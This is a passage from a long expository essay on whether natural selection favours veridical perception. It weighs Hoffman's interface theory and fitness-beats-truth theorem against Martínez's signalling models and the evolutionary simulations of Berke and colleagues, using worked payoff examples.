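# Whether variable environments and flexible goals select for veridical perception

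## What is the dispute about evolution and true perception?

Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Irvine, developed the interface theory of perception with several colleagues. The theory holds that natural selection tunes perception to fitness, meaning success in surviving and reproducing, and that perception tuned this way generally does not mirror the structure of the world. Most vision scientists believe the opposite. *The Interface Theory of Perception* (Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, 2015) quotes several of them, who reason that ancestors who saw more accurately outcompeted those who saw less accurately, so their descendants see accurately too.

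The name comes from a comparison with a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue, rectangular and in the top right corner of the screen, but the file itself has none of these properties. The icon is still a good guide to action, since dragging it to the bin deletes the file, and it works partly because it hides the circuits that do the deleting. In *The Interface Theory of Perception*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the 2015 article, Hoffman extends the comparison to space, time and physical objects. He also responds to the objection that anyone who thinks a rattlesnake is only an icon should pick it up. He replies that people have good reason to take icons seriously, because careless dragging can destroy months of work, but no reason to take them literally.

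One reply to the theory is that only fitness matters to selection, but an organism with many goals or in changing surroundings does best when its perception tracks the world. The case for the theory rests largely on small models with a single goal.

### A frog with one goal

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools. The eggs survive best at a middle salinity and die in water that is too fresh or too salty. Each salinity level is a world state, which is one possible condition of the relevant part of the environment. The frog's percepts are the internal states its perception can produce, such as "red" and "green". A perceptual strategy maps world states to percepts, so it determines which salinity levels look red and which look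 green. A payoff function gives the fitness value of each world state for one task.

The payoff function depends on the organism and its task as much as on the world. In Hoffman's example, raw beef has value for a hungry cheetah looking to eat, but none for a sated cheetah looking to mate or for a cow, whatever the cow is doing.

Suppose salinity has eleven levels, with payoffs from freshest to saltiest of 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0 (an illustrative list from Berke and colleagues). The frog has only two percepts, red and green. If it groups the levels by their order, with the lowest six red and the highest five green, the average payoff is 11 for a red pool and 9.2 for a green one. Preferring red then gains the frog very little, because red covers both the best level and one of the worst. If it instead groups the levels by payoff, with the middle five green and the three at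 each end red, a green pool is worth 17.6 on average and a red pool 4.

Suppose the frog meets two pools at a time, each equally likely to be at any level, and takes the one with the more promising colour, or either one if the colours match. Grouping by payoff earns an average of 13.6 per choice, while a frog that knew every payoff exactly would earn 14.4. Splitting the levels evenly by order earns 10.6, barely more than the 10.2 from choosing blindly. The best split by order, which cuts the scale after the third level, earns 11.9. No single cut can match grouping by payoff, because the colour that covers the middle of the scale must also cover at least one of the bad ends.

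An interface strategy groups world states by their payoff, regardless of their order in the world. Its advantage here depends on the frog having fewer percepts than there are levels. With eleven percepts, the frog could assign one to each level, learn each level's payoff and choose perfectly.

The advantage also depends on a payoff that rises and then falls. A monotonic payoff only rises, or only falls, as the quantity in the world rises. If egg survival climbed steadily with salinity, from 0 at the freshest level to 20 at the saltiest in steps of two, the saltiest levels would have the best payoffs, and grouping levels by payoff would be the same as grouping them by order. The even split would then separate pools with an average payoff of 5 from pools with an average of 16. The old grouping of middle against ends would give both colours an average of 10, so colour would not help the frog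 choose. Hoffman and colleagues accept this exception but think it is rare. Too little or too much water kills, as does too little or too much salt, and any body that has to keep its internal conditions steady will face many payoffs that peak in the middle.

The ordered strategy can still fail when it has a few more percepts. In *Computational evolutionary perception*, Hoffman and Singh (2012) describe a case with four colours and a quantity running from 0 to 100, where the payoff peaks at 25 and at 75. If the scale is divided into four equal bands, each band holds the same mix of good and bad states, so all four colours have the same expected payoff. An organism choosing between a poor territory at 48 and a rich one at 71 sees two different colours but can't tell from them which territory is better. If the four colours were assigned by payoff instead, it would choose the rich one.

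### Games and theorems with a single payoff

In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) set strategies of this sort against each other in evolutionary games. Pairs of agents choose territories and collect payoffs, and a strategy that collects more takes a larger share of the next generation. In the simplest games, an agent with two ordered percepts often drove out one that perceived exact quantities, because it lost less of its payoff to gathering information and got to choose first. Mark and colleagues acknowledged that this showed only that perceiving part of the truth can take fewer resources than perceiving all of it, so they went on to a three-way contest.

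In this game, each territory held between 1 and 100 units of a resource, and the payoff was a bell curve with its peak at 50. The "truth" strategy perceived the exact quantity. A "critical realist" had three percepts arranged by quantity, and an interface strategy had three percepts arranged by payoff. The interface strategy did better than the critical realist against every opponent, even when no points were deducted for information (against a critical-realist opponent, for example, it scored 63.2 points to 60.2). Without deductions, truth beat both rivals. It lost to the interface strategy only when the deduction for its information exceeded about 4 percent of its expected payoff. That threshold fell to 2.8 percent with thirty territories and to 0.5 percent with thirty resources in each territory. Mark and colleagues concluded only that selection *can* drive truth to extinction, not that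 it always does, and they listed the unchanging environment as one of their simplifications.

In later work summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, Justin Mark let strategies evolve from random beginnings. Simulated robots gathered cans from squares that each held 0 to 10 cans, with the highest payoff at 5. The robots saw each square as either red or green, which allowed 2,048 strategies for assigning colours to quantities. After 500 generations, the skilled foragers all used one of two strategies. One assigned red to 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and green to 2 to 8, and the other reversed the colours.

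Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017), in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, then proved a general result, the fitness-beats-truth theorem. It compares two strategies for choosing between options using the same sensory states. The "truth" strategy finds the world state that most probably caused each sensory state and uses the fitness of that world state alone. The "fitness-only" strategy averages the fitness of all the world states that could have caused the sensory state, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks the option with the highest expected fitness, so by construction no other rule using the same signals can have higher expected fitness. The truth strategy loses when an unlikely world state has a large enough effect on expected fitness. In the worked example there are three foods, with fitness values of 20, 4 and 3. One sensory state most probably comes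 from the food worth 4 and another from the food worth 3, so the truth strategy takes the first, which yields 5 on average. The second yields 6.6, because it more often comes from the rare food worth 20. For randomly chosen fitness functions and prior probabilities, the chance that fitness-only strictly dominates is at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sensory states, or at least 80 percent with eleven sensory states. The abstract of the 2020 journal version, which has the same title, makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception involves inference to states of the objective world.

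Since both strategies receive the same sensory states, the theorem is about how best to use a signal and does not settle which signals are worth having. Interface theorists have a separate argument for that, based on payoff functions. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) asked how often a payoff function preserves the structure of the world. With *n* world states and *m* possible payoff values, there are *mⁿ* payoff functions. Excluding those that never reach the maximum payoff leaves *mⁿ* − (*m* − 1)*ⁿ*. Of these, only about 2 × C(*n* + *m* − 2, *m* − 1) respect the order of the states by never falling or never rising, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With eleven states and eleven payoff values, the share is about two in a million, and it goes to zero as the number of states grows. They proved similar results for symmetries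 and for the structures used in probability theory.

The count treats every payoff function as equally likely, including jagged ones that no organism is likely to meet. Prakash and colleagues defend this as the only unbiased choice and say that anyone who prefers another weighting must derive it from the logic of natural selection. That is a lot to ask of critics. Berke and colleagues, for instance, assume that neighbouring states have similar payoffs, on the ground that perceiving a dimension would otherwise be pointless. Still, a smooth payoff function need not preserve the order of the states. The frog's payoff curve is smooth but changes direction in the middle. The figure of nearly zero is therefore weak evidence about real organisms, and the homeostasis argument is stronger because it points to actual cases such as salt and oxygen.

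### Two meanings of "veridical"

Both sides ask about "veridical", or truthful, perception, but the word has two meanings in this dispute. In one sense, a strategy is veridical if it is order-preserving, meaning that its percepts can be ranked so that the ranking never contradicts the order of the world states. For example, a strategy that shows six low levels as red and five high levels as green preserves order, but one that shows the middle levels as green and both ends as red does not. Berke and colleagues use the word in this sense, and so do Hoffman and colleagues when they discuss quantities. In the other sense, a strategy is veridical if it is fully discriminating, meaning that it gives every world state its own percept, in any arrangement. The "truth" agent of the 2010 games is fully discriminating, and some later theorems define veridicality by this property alone.

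Perception can preserve order without preserving all information, and the reverse. The frog with the even split preserves order but cannot tell the freshest pool from one in the middle of the scale. A frog with eleven percepts assigned at random, one to each level, would lose no information, but the percepts themselves need not show that the third level lies between the second and the fourth. An outsider who knew the code could rank them correctly, but the frog might not be able to. The fitness-beats-truth theorem uses "truth" in a third sense, for a strategy that guesses the most probable world state. Papers in this debate switch between the first two senses, often without remark. The distinction matters because in the 2010 games the order-preserving agent lost to the interface strategy whatever the fitness penalty for information, while the fully discriminating agent lost only when the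 penalty was high.

### The reply from flexibility

The idea that many goals favour objective perception is older than the interface theory. David Marr, the neuroscientist whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped the modern study of sight, thought that simple animals manage without objective perception. On his account, a frog detects small, moving, black spots of about the right size rather than flies as such, while human vision computes objective properties of surfaces. Marr only hinted at why human vision evolved this way, in a line that Hoffman and Singh quote: "The payoff is more flexibility". It also required a more complex analysis, and so more time and a bigger brain. Hoffman and Singh take him to mean that a creature with a large repertoire of behaviour needs descriptions of the world that can guide the right choice in each situation.

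The frog example shows what Marr may have meant. Berke and colleagues suppose that the frog also eats fly larvae, and that the most nutritious larvae live in fresh water. A frog whose two colours are tuned to egg-laying sees the freshest and the saltiest pools as the same red, so it can't tell them apart when it is hungry and needs to find the freshest.

Hoffman and Singh recognized the problem and described two ways evolution might deal with it. An organism could develop a separate set of percepts for each type of action, until the number of sets became unmanageable. Or it could develop percepts that serve several actions well enough, but none perfectly. They thought it extremely unlikely that a single set would serve every action, and expected a handful of sets, each serving a group of similar tasks. They suspected that these general-purpose percepts would not come closer to the truth as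 the tasks multiplied. A shared strategy would be a compromise between payoff functions, like a regression line fitted to scattered points, and they saw "no principled reason" why the best compromise should also carry the most information about the world.

A little arithmetic shows why neither side could win this by intuition. Keep the egg payoffs as before, and let the feeding payoff fall steadily from 20 at the freshest level to 0 at the saltiest. The frog knows whether it is feeding or laying and can prefer red for one task and green for the other, but the colours themselves stay put. With two pools to choose from, the average payoffs are these:

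| Levels seen as red (the rest are green) | Egg-laying | Feeding | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 9–11 (tuned to eggs) | 13.55 | 10.00 | 11.78 |
| 1–6 (even split by order) | 10.63 | 12.73 | 11.68 |
| 1–3 (uneven split by order) | 11.87 | 12.18 | 12.02 |
| 1–3 and 10–11 (a compromise) | 13.54 | 10.55 | 12.04 |

Adding one goal is enough for an order-preserving strategy to outperform the strategy tuned to eggs, which is useless for feeding. This favours Marr. But the compromise strategy in the last row, which still groups the two saltiest levels with the three freshest, does slightly better than both, and it is the kind of best-fit solution Hoffman and Singh expected.

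The fitness-beats-truth theorem does not settle the question either. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues note that it also covers fitness functions that change over time, because both strategies face the same function at any given moment. This is correct, but it assumes the organism can work out expected fitness for each new function from the sensory states it already has. A frog that sees fresh and salty pools as the same red cannot tell them apart by any further calculation.

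Hoffman and Singh said the question would remain open until someone developed and studied detailed mathematical models of the process. Ten years later, Berke and colleagues reported that the interface theorists had not built such models, so they ran their own simulations with up to 2,000 payoff functions.

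## What happens when the same cue calls for different actions in different contexts?

Even if the colours around it never change, a frog can prefer red when it feeds and green when it lays eggs. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, the philosopher Manolo Martínez (2019) modelled a similar case, in which an animal meets the same cue in two contexts and does best to respond differently in each. In this model, the most useful perceptual strategy preserves the order of things in the world. Martínez concludes that Hoffman's result holds only for animals with very rigid behaviour.

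Martínez came to the question from the philosophy of mind, where many philosophers explain what makes an internal state represent something by treating it as a signal from a sender to a receiver, which acts on it. If selection keeps only the signals that lead to useful actions, Hoffman's doubt about perception applies to this approach too. For this reason, Martínez kept the new model as close as possible to Hoffman's games.

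### One cue and one payoff

The sender in the model stands for something like the visual cortex, and the receiver for something like the motor cortex. The sender observes a world state, which is a cue with a value between 0 and 1, such as a banana's colour on a scale from green to yellow. It turns this cue into one of four signals, or percepts: red, yellow, green or blue. The animal meets three bananas at a time. Following a rule that Martínez calls "Simple", the receiver always ranks the signals in the order blue, green, yellow, red, takes the banana with the highest-ranking signal, and picks at random if there is a tie.

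If yellower bananas are always better, with a payoff equal to the cue value, the best strategy is order-preserving and earns 0.736 on average, compared with 0.75 for a receiver that knew every value exactly. But bananas eventually turn black, so Martínez extends the scale from green through yellow to black and makes the payoff a bell curve that peaks at 1 when the value is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

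The best order-preserving strategy now earns only 0.479, compared with about 0.376 for picking at random. Blue stands for the top of the scale, so it has to cover the best bananas and all those to the right of them. The receiver will therefore take a black banana worth nothing over a greenish one worth 0.41. The best interface strategy earns 0.675. It uses blue only for a narrow band around the peak, and each of the other signals for a pair of matching bands, one on each side of the peak. So far, these results match those of the single-payoff games.

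### Two kinds of tree

One of Hoffman's examples is an Australian jewel beetle whose males try to mate with beer bottles, apparently because the shiny brown glass resembles a female's wing cases. In this beetle, one percept triggers one action. Martínez points out that other insects are less rigid. Some bark beetles choose a host tree by its odour only if the bark is also the right colour, and hawkmoths visit a flower with the right scent only if it also looks right.

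In the bark-beetle version of the model, the cue is the concentration of an odour. The bark is dark or light with equal probability, and the payoff peaks at an odour of 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, again with a standard deviation of 0.15. An odour of 0.2 therefore earns the maximum payoff on dark bark and almost nothing on light bark. The sender registers only the odour, while the receiver learns the bark colour through another sense.

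Martínez compares three strategies. A sender tuned to light bark alone does very badly on dark bark and earns 0.395 overall. A sender that uses blue for odours near either peak earns 0.438, because half the odours that produce blue are wrong for the current tree. The third sender divides the odour scale into four ordered bands, and its receiver takes the highest signal when the bark is light and the lowest when it is dark. Together they earn 0.661, about 50 percent more than the better of the two interface strategies.

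The advantage depends on the distance between the peaks. Martínez varied this distance, keeping both peaks equally far from the middle of the scale. The order-preserving strategy won when the peaks were more than about one standard deviation apart. When they were closer, the two contexts called for much the same choices and an interface strategy won.

### Rigid and flexible responses

Martínez takes the explanation from Kim Sterelny's book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett 2015) sets out Sterelny's argument in detail. Sterelny starts with cue-driven animals, in which a single cue triggers a specific behaviour. A cockroach, for example, runs when its hair cells register a gust of air. This works in an informationally transparent environment, where simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal. In a translucent environment, the things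 that matter map onto cues in complex, one-to-many ways. Sterelny calls an environment hostile if other organisms cause this complexity, as when predators copy the flashes that fireflies use to find mates.

Animals can cope with such environments by combining cues. Reed warblers decide whether an egg belongs to a cuckoo from its size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether they have recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. Animals can also respond more flexibly. Sterelny calls a response narrow-banded if a percept always leads to the same action, and broad-banded if the animal has many possible responses to it. An animal with both abilities can have what Sterelny calls decoupled representations, internal states that track part of the world but don't have the function of controlling any particular behaviour. Martínez reads Hoffman's agents as entirely cue-driven, since the cue determines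 the signal and the signal determines the action. The bark beetle's response is slightly broader, because the same odour signal can lead it to accept one tree and reject another.

It is unclear how many animals this describes. Sterelny suspected that decoupled representations appeared late in evolution, perhaps with the social life of great apes. Christensen (2009), in *The decoupled representation theory of the evolution of cognition*, argued that they are everywhere among multicellular animals once the idea is properly understood. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, worried that breadth of response is too easy to find. A vervet monkey that sees a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight or just become more alert, but each response may be tied to a different percept, such as a near eagle or a distant one. Papineau preferred a stricter test, in which the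 same percept leads to different actions when the animal wants different things. An animal might climb a fruit tree when hungry but shelter under it when hot.

The bark beetle fails Papineau's test because bark colour is something it perceives, not something it wants. The arithmetic is the same either way, since the receiver needs to know which payoff function applies whether it learns this from the bark or from its own hunger. But it does matter whether that information arrives before or after the sender has reduced the odour to four signals.

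Sterelny also conjectured that decoupling favours accuracy. An alarm tied to one action can make many errors if they do little harm, but the same tolerance does not extend to a state that guides many actions. Autzen (2017), in *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, tested this with a simple model of predator detection in which missing a predator is more harmful than a false alarm. One detector misses 10 percent of predators and gives false alarms 5 percent of the time, and the other has these rates reversed. When detection is tightly linked to escape, the second detector does better if predators are present half the time (0.953 against 0.943), but the first does better if they are present 1 percent of the time (0.974 against 0.950). Which detector does better therefore depends on how often each error occurs as well as how harmful it is.

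When Autzen loosened the link between detection and action, reducing misses still raised fitness, as Sterelny expected, but by less than with a tight link. Loosening the link therefore does not by itself make accuracy more valuable. In the beetle model, accuracy becomes more valuable because the two contexts have conflicting requirements.

### Synergy and redundancy

According to Martínez, Sterelny emphasised redundancy, in which several cues indicate the same thing and can back each other up. Martínez thinks synergy matters more. Two sources are synergistic if an animal can learn something from both together that it can't learn from either alone. Bark colour alone gives the beetle no reason to prefer any of its three options, and an odour of 0.2 alone could mean an excellent host or a useless one. With both, the beetle can tell which option is best. A sender that lacks half the information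 can't calculate the payoff, so it does better to report the odour and let the receiver combine it with the bark colour. Martínez concludes that truth-tracking signals are necessary whenever information about usefulness is synergistic.

This is too strong if tracking the truth means preserving order. Suppose that on dark bark the best odour is 0.5 and the payoff falls equally on both sides, while on light bark the payoffs are reversed, so the extremes are best and 0.5 is worst. Every odour then has the same average payoff across the two contexts. Neither odour nor bark colour helps on its own, so the synergy is complete. Yet the best way to use four signals is to group odours by their distance from 0.5, since 0.3 and 0.7 have the same payoff as each other on either bark. This is an interface strategy, and the receiver only has to reverse its preference when the bark changes. Dalla Riva (2026),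 in *Between Interface and Truth*, makes the general point that selection preserves the distinctions a set of tasks requires, and these tasks never require the beetle to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

Martínez's argument also requires the two kinds of information to stay separate until after the sender has signalled. A sender that registered both odour and bark colour could signal the payoff directly. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash describe simulations of this kind in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, with payoffs that depend on several aspects of the world at once. If the payoff is non-monotonic in those aspects, the best perceptual strategies generally mix them so completely that no one could recover them from the percepts. Synergy between two features of the world can therefore favour either veridical or non-veridical perception, depending on whether the animal combines them after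 the bottleneck or before it.

### Does the interface theory confuse perception with behaviour?

In *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary for the Psychonomic Society, John Hummel had already objected that the original games equate what an organism sees with what it does. In one illustration of the theory, a resource runs from 0 to 100 with the best payoff at 50, and the "veridical" organism sees it in four equal bands. The boundary between the two middle bands falls exactly on 50, so the organism can't tell which side of its band is the good one. Hummel proposed centring one of the bands on 50 and letting the organism evolve or learn its readout, the step from percept to action. The organism would then do much better.

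Hummel added that payoffs change. If the best quantity is 50 today and 75 tomorrow, an organism with ordered percepts can learn to choose 75 instead. An interface organism tuned to 50 sees 75 and 25 as the same, so it cannot learn to choose 75 over 25.

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replied that their games did separate perception from action, because they assumed that every organism acted optimally on whatever it perceived. Their evolving foragers also had separate genes for perception and action. This answers the charge that they confused the two, and it fits the results of the 2010 games, where the order-preserving agent scored only about 5 percent lower than the interface strategy. In Martínez's version the deficit is 29 percent, because the Simple rule makes the receiver prefer the top of the scale even when the best bananas are in the middle.

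They also said that shifting the bands makes the percepts a worse estimate of the true quantity, and so less veridical. That is correct for an organism trying to minimise its error, but the shifted bands still preserve order, which is the standard they use to classify strategies in their simulations.

They saw no reason why interface strategies should adapt to changing payoffs more slowly than veridical ones. Martínez's banana model can test this if we assume that every cue value is equally likely and that each strategy uses the best readout for the current payoff. Four equal bands earn about 0.60 whether the payoff peaks at 0.5 or 0.75. The interface strategy tuned to a peak at 0.5 drops from 0.675 to about 0.43 when the peak moves to 0.75. It can recover only by changing its percepts, so their reply works only if perception can change as quickly as a learned preference.

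### The same readout for every strategy

Martínez's comparisons also change when every strategy has the best possible readout. In the banana model, an order-preserving strategy that cuts the scale at about 0.23, 0.39 and 0.66 earns 0.65 if the receiver can prefer a middle signal. The interface strategy still earns more, at 0.675, but most of its original lead came from the Simple rule.

The beetle model is instead unfair to the two interface strategies, because only the order-preserving strategy has a receiver that uses the bark colour. The interface strategies' scores are consistent with a receiver that ranks the signals the same way on every tree. But any beetle that can see the bark could reverse its preference depending on the bark's colour, whatever its signals are.

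A sender tuned to light bark uses blue for odours from 0.69 to 0.91, green for 0.59 to 0.69 and 0.91 to 1, yellow for 0.44 to 0.59, and red for everything lower. On dark bark, a receiver that always chooses blue gets a payoff of about 0.08. A receiver that chooses red gets 0.62, because this sender uses red for nearly all the odours that suit dark bark. The table gives average payoffs over both contexts, with every odour equally likely. The first column uses the best single ranking of the signals for both contexts, and the second uses the best ranking for each context.

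| Signals | Receiver ignores the bark | Receiver uses the bark |
|---|---|---|
| Order-preserving, cut at 0.33, 0.50 and 0.67 | 0.401 | 0.641 |
| Tuned to light bark | 0.413 | 0.638 |
| Tuned to light bark, but with red ending at 0.35 | 0.422 | 0.646 |
| Tuned to both peaks at once | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Nearly all the gain comes from letting the receiver use the bark. When it can, the order-preserving strategy no longer has a clear advantage, and a strategy that wraps green around blue does slightly better. The order-preserving strategy also scores lower than the 0.661 Martínez gives for it. That figure is probably a slip, because even a sender that could retune its four signals for each kind of tree would score only about 0.66, and a fixed set of ordered bands should score less.

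The strategy tuned to both peaks gives odours of 0.2 and 0.8 the same signal, so no receiver can tell them apart and a better readout doesn't help. This part of Martínez's argument still holds. When two contexts call for opposite choices, a sender that merges the best odour for one with the best odour for the other does much worse, and acting more cleverly can't make up the loss.

Martínez's peaks also lie near the ends of the scale, where taking the highest or the lowest signal works well. Suppose the dark-bark payoff peaked at 0.5 instead of 0.2. With order-preserving signals, a receiver that could only take the highest or the lowest would earn about 0.55 at best. A receiver that could prefer any signal would earn 0.64, with cuts at 0.37, 0.62 and 0.90. If the sender instead grouped odours by their distance from 0.5, that second receiver would earn about 0.55, because the signals would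 confuse high odours with low ones on light bark. But if the sender wrapped one signal around the peak at 0.8, the receiver would earn 0.63, almost as much as with order-preserving signals.

Two contexts are therefore enough to make an interface fail if it is tuned to the wrong distinctions, but too few to show that preserving order is itself an advantage. Berke and colleagues tested this idea with many more payoff functions and let every agent use the best readout for the current function.

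## Does veridical perception evolve in simulations when goals multiply?

Berke and colleagues, psychologists at Yale, base their argument on two claims about perception. The first is that perception serves many goals that have little to do with each other. Someone looking at an apple may want to eat it or, if a predator turns up, to throw it, and the best apple for eating may be a poor one for throwing. The second is that a change of goal doesn't change perception, so the apple looks the same to a frightened person as to a hungry one.

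Berke and colleagues think a fixed perceptual system that serves many goals does best by being veridical, because it can't be tuned to each goal. Their argument against the interface theory needs perception to be fixed and goals to be many. If perception could change with the goal, an organism could have a separate interface for each goal, and none of them would need to be veridical. If an organism had only one goal, selection could tune a fixed system to it. The argument therefore depends on cognitive impenetrability, the thesis that a perceiver's goals and beliefs do not change how a stimulus is turned into a percept. Psychologists still dispute this thesis, which does allow the readout of the percept to change.

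An interface theorist could answer that selection will average all the payoff functions and tune perception to the result. Berke and colleagues reply that an organism never receives the average payoff of an apple, only the payoff for what it is doing. Suppose the payoff is highest in fresh water for one task and in salty water for another. The average payoff could be the same at every level of salinity. A frog whose perception was tuned to this average would learn nothing about salinity, although salinity matters for both tasks.

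### The design

The simulations follow Justin Mark's as closely as possible, with eleven ordered states and two colours, red and green. Each agent keeps one perceptual strategy for life. Each run starts with 1,000 agents whose strategies are random.

In every generation, all the agents face the same 100 choices. For each choice, the program draws a payoff function from the pool for that run and offers between 2 and 11 different states. The agent knows the current payoff function, works out whether red or green states pay more on average, and picks a state of the better-paying colour.

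Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff. Each child copies one parent's strategy, but each of the eleven colours has a 0.001 chance of flipping, so about 99 percent of children are exact copies. Mark's simulations also combined the strategies of two parents. Berke and colleagues dropped this step because a copy is more likely to keep what worked for the parent.

The payoff functions come from beta distributions, a family of curves on a bounded scale. The program chose the position of each peak uniformly at random and varied its sharpness. The scale is divided into eleven equal parts, one for each state, and a state's payoff is the area under the curve over its part, so every function has the same total payoff. The program discarded monotonic functions.

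In their main study, Berke and colleagues tested nine pool sizes, from one payoff function to 2,000, and ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each size. In a second study, they ran another 9,000 simulations of 500 generations, using only two payoff functions in each and varying how much the two overlapped.

### The results

With one payoff function, the most common strategy at the end was veridical (order-preserving) in 8 percent of runs. That share rose to 12 percent with five functions, exceeded 50 percent with 200, and reached 97 percent with 2,000.

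The 8 percent seem to have preserved order by accident. They arose when the payoff function was higher at one end of the scale than at the other, so separating good states from bad ones also kept the states in order. These strategies typically divided the scale unevenly, such as into three red states and eight green ones. The strategies that won with 2,000 functions nearly always divided it into groups of five and six.

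Individual agents were a little less uniform than one would expect from the 97 percent figure. In the final generation of the runs with 2,000 functions, 82 percent of agents divided the scale into blocks of five and six states, and 2 percent had another order-preserving strategy. A further 11 percent differed from an order-preserving strategy only in the colour of the state at one end of the scale. For example, states 1 to 6 and state 11 might be green and the rest red.

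In the second study, with only two tasks, a veridical strategy came to dominate in every run when the two payoff functions overlapped by only about 10 percent. It dominated in 91 percent of runs when the overlap was about 50 percent, and in about 10 percent of runs when the functions were nearly identical. Berke and colleagues conclude that the variety of tasks matters as well as their number.

### What "veridical" amounts to with two colours

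With two colours, an order-preserving strategy cuts the scale once. There are ten places to cut and two ways to assign the colours, which makes 20 strategies. The two strategies that show every state in the same colour also count, since they never contradict the order, so the total is 22 out of 2,048. Berke and colleagues give 24, perhaps because they counted each single-coloured strategy twice, but the error does not affect their results.

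With the winning strategy, an agent can therefore perceive whether a state is in the lower or upper half of the scale. This provides 0.99 bits of information, while identifying one of eleven equally likely states would take 3.46 bits. An interface strategy that shows states 4 to 8 as green and the other six as red also provides 0.99 bits. Selection in these simulations changes which information agents get about the world without increasing the amount.

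One bit is also compatible with many orderings. Eleven states can be ordered in about 39.9 million ways, and a strategy that separates 1 to 5 from 6 to 11 fits 172,800 of them, because it doesn't determine the order within each group. This gives some support to an argument Prakash and colleagues made about single payoff functions. In response to the objection that a payoff function might come close to preserving the structure of the world, they argued that it would then come just as close to preserving countless structures that the world does not have.

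### Why the middle cut wins

A simplified version of the simulation shows where the advantage comes from. It has nine equally common tasks, one for each peak from state 2 to state 10. Each task has a payoff of 8 at its peak, 6 at the states on either side and 0 elsewhere. The agent is offered 2 to 11 states and chooses as in the simulations. Choosing at random would give an average payoff of 1.82. The table gives the average payoff for several strategies.

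| States that share one colour (the rest have the other) | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1–5 (middle cut) | 3.27 |
| 7–10 (middle cut, but with state 11 in the wrong colour) | 3.23 |
| 4–8 (middle against ends) | 3.11 |
| 1–3 (uneven cut) | 2.98 |
| 3–9 (tuned to the average payoff) | 2.74 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 (alternating) | 2.15 |

The middle cut does well for two separate reasons. It divides the states almost evenly, and it keeps neighbouring states together.

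The even division helps because the peaks are spread evenly. Suppose each task rewarded only one state, and each of the eleven states was the peak in one task. If *r* states share one colour and the rest share the other, the agent's gain over blind choice is proportional to *r*(11 − *r*) / [*r*(11 − *r*) + 12]. This expression equals 0.45 when one state is set against ten and 0.71 when five are set against six. A colour that covers a single state is very informative when that state is the peak, but in the other ten tasks it only helps the agent avoid one bad state.

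The formula does not depend on *which* states share a colour, so with payoffs this narrow, the middle cut would do no better than any other division into five and six, including a random one. Its other advantage appears only when neighbouring states have similar payoffs. Every boundary between red and green then splits the payoff humps around it, and a task is harder to do well when its good states have different colours. The middle cut has one boundary and splits two of the nine humps. Giving the middle one colour and both ends the other creates two boundaries and splits four humps, and alternating the colours splits all nine.

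The table also helps explain why 11 percent of agents have one state in the wrong colour. Giving state 11 the wrong colour lowers the payoff by only about 1 percent, so selection removes this mistake slowly while mutation keeps producing it. The table supports the reply about averages too. The average payoff over the nine tasks is the same from state 3 to state 9 and lower at the ends, but an agent tuned to that average does much worse than one with a single cut in the middle.

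### Number and variety

Nine tasks are enough for the middle cut to win in this example because their peaks are evenly spaced. Berke and colleagues drew their payoff functions at random. A small random sample usually has gaps in some parts of the scale and clusters in others, so a strategy tuned to one of the clusters can do best.

The example roughly shows how many random tasks it takes to even this out. The strategy that sets the middle against the ends trails the middle cut by 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1 from task to task. Over 25 random tasks, the typical error in the average is about 0.20, so the interface strategy will often come out ahead by luck. Over 200 tasks the error falls to 0.07 and this becomes rare. The strategy with state 11 in the wrong colour trails by only 0.04, which is about the size of its typical error over 200 tasks, but over 2,000 tasks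 that error falls to 0.01. The payoff functions in the real simulations had varying widths, so these figures won't carry over exactly, but they fit a result of just over half with 200 functions and nearly all with 2,000.

This suggests that the number of tasks matters mainly because more random tasks cover the scale more evenly. Dalla Riva has some evidence for this from simulations with eleven states, two percepts and payoffs from beta distributions. Each generation faced newly drawn tasks, so a lineage met the whole range over time even if each generation faced only one. Populations ended up with about the same average error whether they faced 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 tasks per generation. Having more tasks mostly made the change in error over generations less noisy.

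Similarly, each agent in Berke and colleagues' simulations faced at most 100 of the 2,000 payoff functions, because it made only 100 choices in its lifetime. The rest came up in other generations.

The study with two tasks is harder to interpret, because low overlap between tasks does not always favour strategies that preserve order. Suppose two equally common tasks have the same payoffs as before, one peaking at state 4 and the other at state 8. No state has a payoff in both tasks, so the overlap is zero. The best order-preserving strategy, a cut near the middle, earns 3.53, but an agent that gives one colour to states 3 to 5 and the other colour to everything else earns 4.15. This agent does very well at the first task and still gains something in the second by avoiding states 3 to 5, which are worthless there.

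If the peaks move to states 2 and 10, the overlap is still zero, and the best strategy is still to pick out the three states rewarded in one of the tasks, which again yields 4.15. These are now states 1 to 3, at the end of the scale, so the strategy counts as veridical even though the agent is no less specialised than before.

The pairs with little overlap in the second study were probably of this latter kind. Berke and colleagues used flatter payoff curves there than in the main study, to examine large overlaps in detail. Two flat curves can overlap by only 10 percent if they lean towards opposite ends of the scale. A curve that leans towards one end often favours a single cut even when it is the only task, which is how the accidental 8 percent arose. Some of the rise to 100 percent may therefore be due to the positions of the peaks rather than the conflict between the tasks. Running each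 payoff function of a pair on its own would help separate the two effects, but Berke and colleagues do not report such runs.

The result also depends on each payoff function having a single hump. As in the bark-beetle example, an interface strategy does best when one task has its payoffs in the middle of the scale and the other at the two ends, even if the tasks do not overlap. A different task favors veridical perception only if it requires distinctions that follow the order of the world.

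### Was the test stacked against veridical perception?

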